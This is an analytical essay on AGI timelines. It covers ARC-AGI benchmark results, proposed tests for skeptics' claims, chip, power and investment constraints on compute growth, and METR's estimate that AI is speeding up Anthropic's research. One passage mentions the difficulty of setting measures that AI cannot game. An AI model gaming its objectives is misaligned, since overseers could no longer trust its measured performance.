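| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

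One weakness of AI models that looked fundamental in the spring had largely disappeared by the autumn. In May, ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two leading models to learn why they failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models noticed what individual actions did but couldn't combine these observations to understand the game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

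The size of the improvement depends on how much information the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it saves, while the developer's settings also preserve its earlier reasoning. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but not software designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems fair, since human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

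A more serious doubt is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's result on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less. When one of the Witness games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from training on similar games.

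### Reliability

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away. One of his complaints about AI was that models kept misreading an unusual program he had written because they had memorized how other programmers usually did things (Willison, 2025). He changed his mind about coding agents within two months. Agents can now complete some programming tasks that take a person a week, but they succeed only about half the time.

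Predictions about office software have been harder to judge. In 2025, Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 an AI could do someone's taxes on request, including finding the receipts, chasing missing invoices and filing the return. Patel bet against this. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra set new records in computer use, but those records don't show that people can safely let it do their taxes unsupervised.

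### Original ideas and judgment

In Newman's slow scenario, AI helps mathematicians with well-defined problems but doesn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs that further AI progress needs. The first half of this now looks much too modest. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly in 88 hours, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is no longer plausible that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out.

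But people had posed both problems long ago, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation sees the results as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Choosing which question to ask, or noticing that a project is failing, is a different skill with much slower feedback.

Patel thinks that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for the same methods to work. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text and whether a change improves its predictions. Cindy Wu objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that useful measures already exist and that advances often spread beyond the task they were made for. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began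 as a way to improve translation.

His reply is convincing for improvements in prediction but less so for judgment about what to build. Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

### Physical skill

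People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control after very little training. Patel infers that hardware is not the main obstacle and that an AI with human-like learning would largely solve robotics. Companies instead collect examples from thousands of homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year. He also expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the online store Steam. Success at either wouldn't be a reason for him to change his median estimate for full automation, which is 2040 even though he expects both. He mainly disagrees with people who expect AGI soon about whether AI can accelerate its own development without much more computing power. He gives this a 10–20% chance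 in the next three years.

Physical skill matters for Newman's definition of AGI but not for a test based on remote jobs.

### Five tests for the end of the decade

Each of these gaps can be turned into a test whose results would favor one side or the other. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Proposed gap | Test | Result against the skeptics | Result for the skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
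| Learning on the job | AI and new employees do the same unfamiliar job for six months with the same feedback, and judges rate their work without knowing who did it | AI improves as much as the median employee | AI stops improving after a few weeks |
| Learning from few examples | AI plays new kinds of games that their designers kept secret until after its release | AI learns in about as many moves as people do | Scores start near zero and rise only after developers can practice |
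| Reliability | AI prepares tax returns for 300 small businesses, including chasing missing invoices | AI makes serious errors no more often than a competent manager | People have to rescue more than one return in ten |
| Judgment | AI and experts rank 200 research proposals in several sciences before anyone knows the results | AI predicts the useful projects better than the experts | AI does clearly worse than the experts |
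| Physical skill | AI and a remote human operator control the same robot in unfamiliar homes | AI matches the operator after similar practice | AI needs extensive new training for each kind of task |

The number of tax returns matters because a small sample can miss rare errors. If AI completes n returns without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 returns and 1% after 300.

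The six-month job would be the most informative test and the hardest to run. It would have to begin by early 2030 to leave time for grading, and the employer would have to give the AI the same access to colleagues and company files as a new employee. Patel has suggested a purer test of originality, which is to train a model only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. However, there is probably too little text from that period to train a capable model.

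ARC Prize plans to launch a version of the games test much sooner, in early 2027. This test, ARC-AGI-4, will have tasks that require new ideas. Scores from the first week will be better evidence than scores a year later, because developers won't have had time to train on the format. A model that matched people in that first week would be strong evidence against Chollet's view that AI depends on preparation.

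### Paid work

Two existing tests use tasks much closer to ordinary jobs. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on entire freelance projects, such as producing an animation or an architectural design, and scores it on whether a client would accept the result.

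When the two benchmarks launched in the autumn of 2025, the best model matched or beat the experts in nearly half of GDPval comparisons, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects acceptably. These scores are too old to show what current models can do, but the difference between them fits the skeptics' argument. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the relevant files, whereas freelance projects leave more for the worker to figure out and have more ways to fail.

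OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. This omission is unfortunate because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A score above 80% on new Remote Labor Index projects by 2029 would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can handle only small, well-defined tasks. A score that stayed below 30% while GDPval scores approached the maximum would support the skeptics. Even a perfect Remote Labor Index score would not resolve Patel's main objection, because a freelancer can finish most of these projects without spending months inside a company.

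### Newman's indicators, two years on

Newman wrote his two scenarios in early 2025. In the slow one, AI keeps improving at tasks with clear answers, but agents remain disappointing well past 2030. Problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for AI, and further progress needs breakthroughs that come only every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not transformed the world.

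In the fast scenario, AI generates much of its own training data and speeds up the experiments that improve it. Researchers find ways for models to learn continuously, keep useful notes and handle messy problems, and agents become truly useful in 2026. Even in this scenario, Newman struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of lucky breakthroughs.

He listed signs the public could watch for. On a fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on almost all of them in 2026.

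| Indicator | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves and spreads beyond checkable tasks | Extraordinary in mathematics, less clear elsewhere | Partly met |
| AI does tasks that require finding information across a company | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks | Partly met |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Much better on unfamiliar games, which don't test resistance to trickery | Unclear |
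| People widely use agents for work lasting hours | Common among programmers | Met in software |
| Users hand over longer and longer tasks | OpenAI's staff assign tasks of up to eight hours | Met in software |
| AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would | Patel still needs a human video editor | Not met |
| A new model advances on many fronts at once | GPT-6 Astra set records in several fields | Met |
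| Investment in data centers keeps growing geometrically | Available computing power still triples each year | Met |
| At least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | Large gains, but no new technique as distinctive | Probably not met |

This falls short of Newman's fast path because two of his most important indicators are missing. But progress has also been faster than in his slow scenario. Agents became useful to programmers years earlier than in that scenario, and AI can now handle problems that take people well over a few hours.

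The missing breakthroughs could mean that AGI is further away than recent results suggest, or that Newman overestimated how many were necessary. He had expected a fast path to AGI to require a solution to continuous learning, but AI solved famous mathematical problems without a public one. The last indicator is therefore somewhat less useful than it seemed in 2025. AI's failure to adapt like a new employee still matters because it is a direct difference between what people do and what AI does.

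### Moving the bar

When AI has passed a test, skeptics have often proposed a harder one. Patel defended this practice in December 2025. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that jobs required more than he had realized. That conclusion is reasonable when the test was only a stand-in for the ability to do a job.

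A skeptic who always responds this way can never be proved wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum user predicted that language models would score well on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would say that companies had gamed it, and ARC-AGI-4 would follow. The scores rose, and ARC-AGI-4 is coming. However, Chollet publicly acknowledged o3's success in 2024, and ARC Prize has always described its tests as measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people.

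Given that aim, the series naturally ends when nobody can design a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4's focus on inventing new ideas may be a sign that such tasks are running out. If most people also struggle with ARC-AGI-4, a low AI score will be much weaker evidence that AI lacks a human ability.

Optimists make the opposite mistake when they treat a high score on one kind of task as a measure of general ability. Several outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the previous OpenAI model's 7.8%, although the two results came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction to its own coverage, gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but on only one kind of game.

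The mathematics results are easy to misread in a similar way. They surprised nearly everyone, and they should make us expect faster progress on any task that AI can practice easily. But they help much less in choosing between Newman's scenarios, because both included rapid gains on problems with clear answers.

Amodei has argued that skills learned on checkable tasks usually carry over to other work. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees but expects AI to do somewhat less well outside the areas it trained on. He adds that many vague jobs contain parts that can be checked separately. If they are right, the grades experts give AI's work on ill-defined projects should rise between now and 2029, perhaps a year or two behind its scores in mathematics and programming. If those grades barely rise over three years while AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems,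 the skeptics' explanation will be much more likely.

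## What will data on chips, electricity and investment show?

Most tests of the skeptics' case would take months or years to run and grade. Todd's claim that compute cannot keep tripling much beyond 2028 is easier to check in advance, because companies order machines and start construction years before the resulting chips are in use. If the claim is wrong, the years around 2030 will be less special than he thinks.

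### The parts of compute growth

A forecaster can break the growth of AI compute into three factors:

growth in AI compute = growth in chip output × growth in AI's share of that output × growth in chip efficiency

Growth in compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. 80,000 Hours estimates that each year spending on AI chips has doubled and their efficiency, meaning the computing power obtained from a given amount of silicon, has risen about 1.6-fold, which gives compute growth of 3.2 times a year.

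AI's share of leading-edge chip output cannot exceed 100%, so it has to stop growing. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's capacity for leading-edge processors in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They could expand quickly by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. Todd now puts AI's share at about half. The two estimates probably define the leading edge differently. If the share is already half, it can only double once more. Doubling over two years would add 41% a year to compute growth, and after that the share could not add any more.

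In Todd's example, a shortage of chipmaking machines limits growth in chip output to 20% a year from 2029, and efficiency improves by 30% a year. Compute then grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which he rounds to 50%.

| Assumption | Annual growth in compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Output +20%, efficiency +30%, AI's share doubling over two years and then constant | 2.2× for two years, then 1.56× | 3.6 years |
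| Output +20%, efficiency +60%, share constant | 1.9× | 3.5 years |
| Output +20%, efficiency +30%, share constant | 1.56× | 5.2 years |

The efficiency figure matters a lot. Todd's lower figure seems reasonable because part of the recent gain came from one-time changes, such as the switch to less precise arithmetic.

The slowdown would also be gradual, because developers keep using their older chips. Suppose total compute has been tripling every year, no chips wear out, and the output of new computing power then grows by only 56% a year. Total compute still doubles in the first year, then grows by 80% in the second and 69% in the third. It takes four years to grow tenfold, compared with 5.2 years if total compute itself grew by 56% a year.

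### Packaging, memory and fabs

The scarcest component has changed several times. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory became the main shortage. By late 2025 the four designers were using 80–85% of packaging capacity and nearly all of this memory, so they can get more of either only if suppliers add capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers of this memory.

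Processors are likely to run short next. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that phone and PC makers had no more capacity to give up. SemiAnalysis reportedly put Nvidia's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer chip capacity in 2027 at over 70%.

TSMC is building quickly. It plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and expects the amount to keep rising. It has nearly 25 construction projects underway, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of its October investor call. They include an extra 3-nanometer chip factory, or fab, that should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

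### Lithography machines

Every new leading-edge fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel expects their supply to be the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

He estimates how many EUV lithography machines AI needs from the chips in one gigawatt of data center capacity. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That is 1.1 million passes, or about 2 million including memory and other chips. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 passes a year. Supplying one gigawatt therefore takes about three and a half machines running for a year.

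This gives a rough check on AI's share of chip output. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on work by the AI Futures Project, estimates that global AI data center capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and is growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, capacity would grow by 36 gigawatts in a year, which would occupy about 126 machines. Dylan Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so AI would be using somewhat under half of them, close to Todd's figure.

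In March, Dylan Patel expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year to slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. ASML's plans have since grown. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 machines this year, planned 30% more for 2027 and was studying a further 30% for 2028. By October it was aiming for 110 in 2028 and considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Its chief executive still expects the company to fall short of demand in both years.

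If chipmakers started 2026 with 275 machines, retire none, and receive 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year after that, the number in use will grow by about 25% a year through 2028, 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030. Todd's 20% looks about right for 2029, though it may be slightly low because ASML is also making its machines faster and upgrading old ones. ASML says its suppliers, including the lens maker Zeiss, are not the limiting factor, although Dylan Patel stressed how slowly they can expand. If ASML is right, output could rise again after the first phase of its new site opens in 2029.

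### Electricity and buildings

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast that power would limit training first and chip production second. Dylan Patel now expects the opposite order, because data centers and power supplies are simpler to build than chip factories. Amazon has completed data centers in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years.

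The power requirements are still very large. Epoch AI expects the largest single training run in 2030 to draw 4–16 gigawatts. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at their current level. Ten times as many chips would need 40% or more, which would require building power plants on an enormous scale.

AI companies can, however, afford expensive electricity. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $700 million, whereas building and equipping a gigawatt of data-center capacity costs roughly $50 billion. Tripling the price of power would add $1.4 billion a year, which a company short of compute could probably bear. Problems with permits, grid connections and local opposition are harder to solve with money.

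### Money

As of April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026). Alphabet has since raised its plan to as much as $205 billion and Amazon to $220 billion. Some of this spending covers higher prices rather than more computing power. Microsoft, for example, attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher prices for memory and other components.

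Future commitments are larger still. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. The total includes some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. They must cover the difference from savings or outside investors, which makes the spending more sensitive to financial markets.

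Investors in those markets have become nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, fell 5.5% on November 5, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. By mid-October, the cost of insuring against defaults in the American technology sector had reached a record. Khaleej Times reported that ASML's shares had fallen from over 45 times expected earnings in June to about 30 times, even as analysts raised their earnings forecasts. One analyst attributed the fall mainly to doubts about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029.

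Falling share prices alone do not stop construction, and demand for chips still exceeds supply. But money would eventually limit growth even if chips did not. If compute per dollar improves by 40% a year, spending has to more than double each year for compute to keep tripling. It would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $15 trillion in 2030, over a tenth of world output. If compute grew by 56% a year instead, spending would need to rise by only 11% a year, unless scarcity pushed prices up. Financing this slower build-out therefore looks quite feasible, but continuing the current trend until 2030 would require AI revenue to grow extraordinarily fast.

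### Why larger projects take longer

Another reason to expect slower growth is that larger computing projects take longer to complete, according to Epoch AI. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but tens of thousands take about half a year to buy, and a data center takes one to two years to build. Even larger projects need new power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

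OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment moves the date to about 2035, even though the growth amounts to less than two tenfold increases. The delays accumulate because investors wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. If each stage multiplies compute by 2.2, the first takes about four months longer than it would at the original pace, the second eight and the fifth 20. Five stages add about five years.

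The estimated delay depends heavily on how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase. If they grow by four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, the same calculation gives a delay of less than two years. Companies have also committed trillions of dollars in 2026 without waiting to see what each stage earns, which weakens one part of the argument. ASML's shortfall supports the other part, that physical work takes longer further up the supply chain.

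### The dispute over growth after 2028

Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, published in September 2025, argued that compute, investment and power use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expected money to be the first limit on growth. The computing power of the largest training systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spent more on each one. On that trend, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would be unaffordable without a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. It was on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028,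 and at the slower rate another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* started from chip supply instead and expected annual growth of 30% in production and 20% in efficiency. Together these give 56% a year, the same as Todd's estimate, which has the two rates swapped. Europe 2031 projects that growth in gigawatts will slow to 25% a year by 2031, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes over ten years. That measure leaves out improvements in computing power per watt.

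Forecasters who expect a slowdown give different causes, such as scarce chips or scarce money, but they all expect compute to keep growing, and most think a tenfold increase would take about five to seven years. They disagree mainly about when the slowdown will start. ASML's plans imply about 25% more machines each year through 2028. With annual efficiency gains of 30–60%, that would let compute grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2 a year once AI's share of chip production stops rising. Until then, growth could stay close to the current trend, so a tripling of compute would refute Todd's forecast if it happened in 2030 but not in 2028.

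One older forecast can be tested sooner. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Sales of AI chips have grown slightly faster than that. If total compute has grown tenfold by the end of 2027, that will be good evidence that forecasters can predict compute from the supply chain.

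### What slower compute would do to capabilities

In the time-horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of the time horizon rises and falls with that of compute. If compute went from tripling each year to growing by 56% a year, the doubling time for task length would lengthen from four months to about ten. In a version that includes research labor, based on the researchers' estimates for OpenAI, the doubling time would be about eight months if the research staff kept growing by 60% a year.

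Suppose the doubling time changes from four months to ten at the start of 2029. The time horizon would be 3.5 times shorter than on the old trend by the end of 2029, and 12 times shorter by the end of 2030. The second difference would be hard to miss, provided that METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

The effect would probably appear later. Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that even a complete halt to growth in compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress. Capability trends could therefore show no obvious slowing at the end of 2030 even if compute growth had begun to slow two years earlier.

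Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which each increase in compute extends the time horizon by less than the last. It projected a seven-year delay in AI reaching 50% reliability on week-long tasks, compared with two years in the main version. GPT-6 Astra has already reached that milestone, which counts against the more pessimistic version.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a different assumption about how compute affects research. In its model, the pace of progress depends on the amount of compute in use rather than on how fast that amount is growing:

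pace of progress = research productivity of current models × (research compute)^½

Quadrupling research compute therefore only doubles the pace. The model starts from an Automated Coder, and by the time AI reaches TED-AI, research is ten times as fast with the same compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would eventually stop in Whitfill's model, but in this one it would continue and speed up as AI improved. The values in *Agreements Have a Clock* are assumptions, so the model is not evidence that this would happen. But it shows that two people could reasonably expect opposite outcomes from the same chip shortage in 2029, depending on how much they think AI can contribute to research.

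### Orders that fix the capacity of 2030

Readers can estimate how much compute will exist at the end of 2030 by working backward from the lead times. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| What has to be ready | Lead time | Latest start for use by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| New leading-edge fab | 4–5 years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 |
| Very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
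| New machines in an existing fab | About 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Smaller data center | 1–2 years | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Purchase of finished chips | About 6 months | Mid-2030 |

The real deadlines are somewhat earlier, because a fab has to make the chips before anyone can install them. But Dylan Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, so Epoch AI's figure, which allows for permits, may be too long for an experienced builder such as TSMC. Either way, most of the decisions that determine capacity in 2030 will have been made by the end of 2028.

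Many of those decisions are public. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML's machines take more than a year to deliver and that some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. TSMC reports its capital budget every quarter, and data centers are visible in aerial photographs. No comparable figures exist for the quality of a model that a company will train in 2030.

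These forecasts have also been fairly stable. Between March and October 2026, the date when ASML was expected to produce over 100 machines a year moved from about 2030 to 2028. This is a large change in annual output, but if output stays at 110 a year, it raises the number of machines in use at the end of 2030 only from about 700 to 755. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for an Automated Coder moved much more in the same seven months.

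Orders set an approximate upper limit on compute in 2030 but don't guarantee that anyone will reach it. Chipmakers can postpone deliveries, and developers can abandon half-built data centers if lenders withdraw. ASML now demands large down payments, which makes cancellation expensive but still possible. A war over Taiwan would invalidate all these projections.

### Why chip counts cannot measure progress toward AGI

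Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of compute. Effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. If training compute grew by only 56% a year, algorithms would have to improve almost eightfold a year, instead of threefold, to maintain that pace. Scarce compute would make this acceleration even harder, but if AI did achieve it, chip data would not show it.

Total compute also doesn't show what companies use it for. Epoch AI pointed out that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. But serving more customers leaves a company fewer chips for research, so growth in training compute could slow before growth in the world's chip supply does. Dylan Patel said in March that Anthropic had too little spare capacity to keep growing at its current pace without discouraging some demand.

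The reason for a slowdown in compute growth also matters. If growth slows while chips are expensive and suppliers are sold out, the limit is physical, and the slowdown is weak evidence about whether the technology works. If growth slows while chip prices fall and companies cancel orders, investors have probably concluded that AI earns less than they hoped. That would be modest evidence for Todd's long scenario, in which AI runs out of well-defined tasks to automate.

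A physical slowdown would barely help distinguish the medium scenario from the long one, because Todd expects it in both. It would mainly confirm his reason for thinking that the yearly chance of AGI will fall. If orders at the end of 2028 imply that compute will still triple in 2030, his "moment of truth" will have moved into the 2030s, and a lack of AGI in 2030 will be weaker evidence that it is far away.

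## How could we tell whether AI is speeding up its own development?

Chip orders can't show whether AI will make up for scarce compute by improving its own algorithms. It might do so through a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then do more of the research that improves algorithms. Many forecasters think the strength of this loop decides the timeline, because little else could sustain progress once growth in compute and in the research workforce slows. If the loop is strong, AGI could arrive soon after AI takes over most AI research; otherwise, progress will slow as growth in the chip supply slows.

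### Uplift, research labor and pace

People who discuss this loop often confuse three quantities. A worker's uplift is how many times more productive that person is with AI. Total research labor is the work of all the researchers plus what AI does on its own. The pace of progress is how fast the resulting models improve, compared with an earlier period.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the working week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes 1.56 times as productive. If everyone at the company gains equally and nobody joins or leaves, total research labor rises by the same factor. Suppose too that labor and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Algorithms then improve √1.56 = 1.25 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of the growth in capabilities and larger training runs for the rest,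 the overall pace rises by only 12.5%.

The gain can be smaller still when researchers have to wait for chips. An experiment might need two days of coding, one day of thought and seven days on the company's computers. Coding ten times as fast shortens it from ten days to 8.2. The researcher can use the saved time to start more experiments only if the company has spare chips. If the chips were already running day and night, the company can gain only by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing time.

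Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward through this chain. For better algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to 2–3 because it is uncertain how much of the speedup is due to AI. Under the square-root rule, research labor must rise four- to ninefold. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months, sustaining the higher pace might take a tenfold increase.

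A tenfold uplift in this sense would speed up progress more than having ten times the staff, because ten people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. Cotra compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If a company reported such an uplift but its progress had not sped up, it would almost certainly be measuring the uplift wrongly.

### Measuring uplift

Controlled trials are the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work, but they have become difficult to run. METR compared how quickly experienced open-source programmers worked with and without AI tools, and found that early-2025 models slowed them down. A second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, suggested that newer models do speed programmers up. But some developers declined to take part and others withheld some of their work, so the true speedup was probably larger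 than the data showed. METR (2026) now considers the method unreliable and is redesigning the study.

Surveys are cheaper, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Software engineers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated it. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about working speed and the value of the work, which can differ if AI mostly makes minor tasks easier. METR still warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions.

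Reported productivity uplift at Anthropic has nevertheless risen very quickly. In February 2026, researchers there said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* For Mythos Preview, released in the spring, the average reported multiplier was four. By October it was about 12 among staff using the company's most capable internal model, The Indian Express reported. A sixfold rise in eight months equals about 15-fold a year.

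In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained that a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely to be true of Mythos. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which had a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

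Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but can exaggerate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that it still implies individual engineers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

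In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd projected from this trend that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

This measure is more relevant than lines of code, since a model that leads a project has to decide what to try next. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the share doesn't show how important the projects were. An AI that led half of a company's projects would do little to speed up development if most of those projects were held up by a lack of chips.

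### METR at Anthropic

The strongest evidence about pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending October 29. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the compute used in each area of research.

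METR measured the pace using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate changes with the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration was not real.

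Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public could not use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models, thezvi notes, could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Outsiders who rely on released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

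METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project came to share this view, although they still disagreed about a good deal. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely because overcoming diminishing returns would take a remarkable increase in other inputs. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

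METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI helped mostly by assisting people and had so far made few contributions fully autonomously. METR treated the reports of twelvefold productivity as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. It also pointed out that a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the company.

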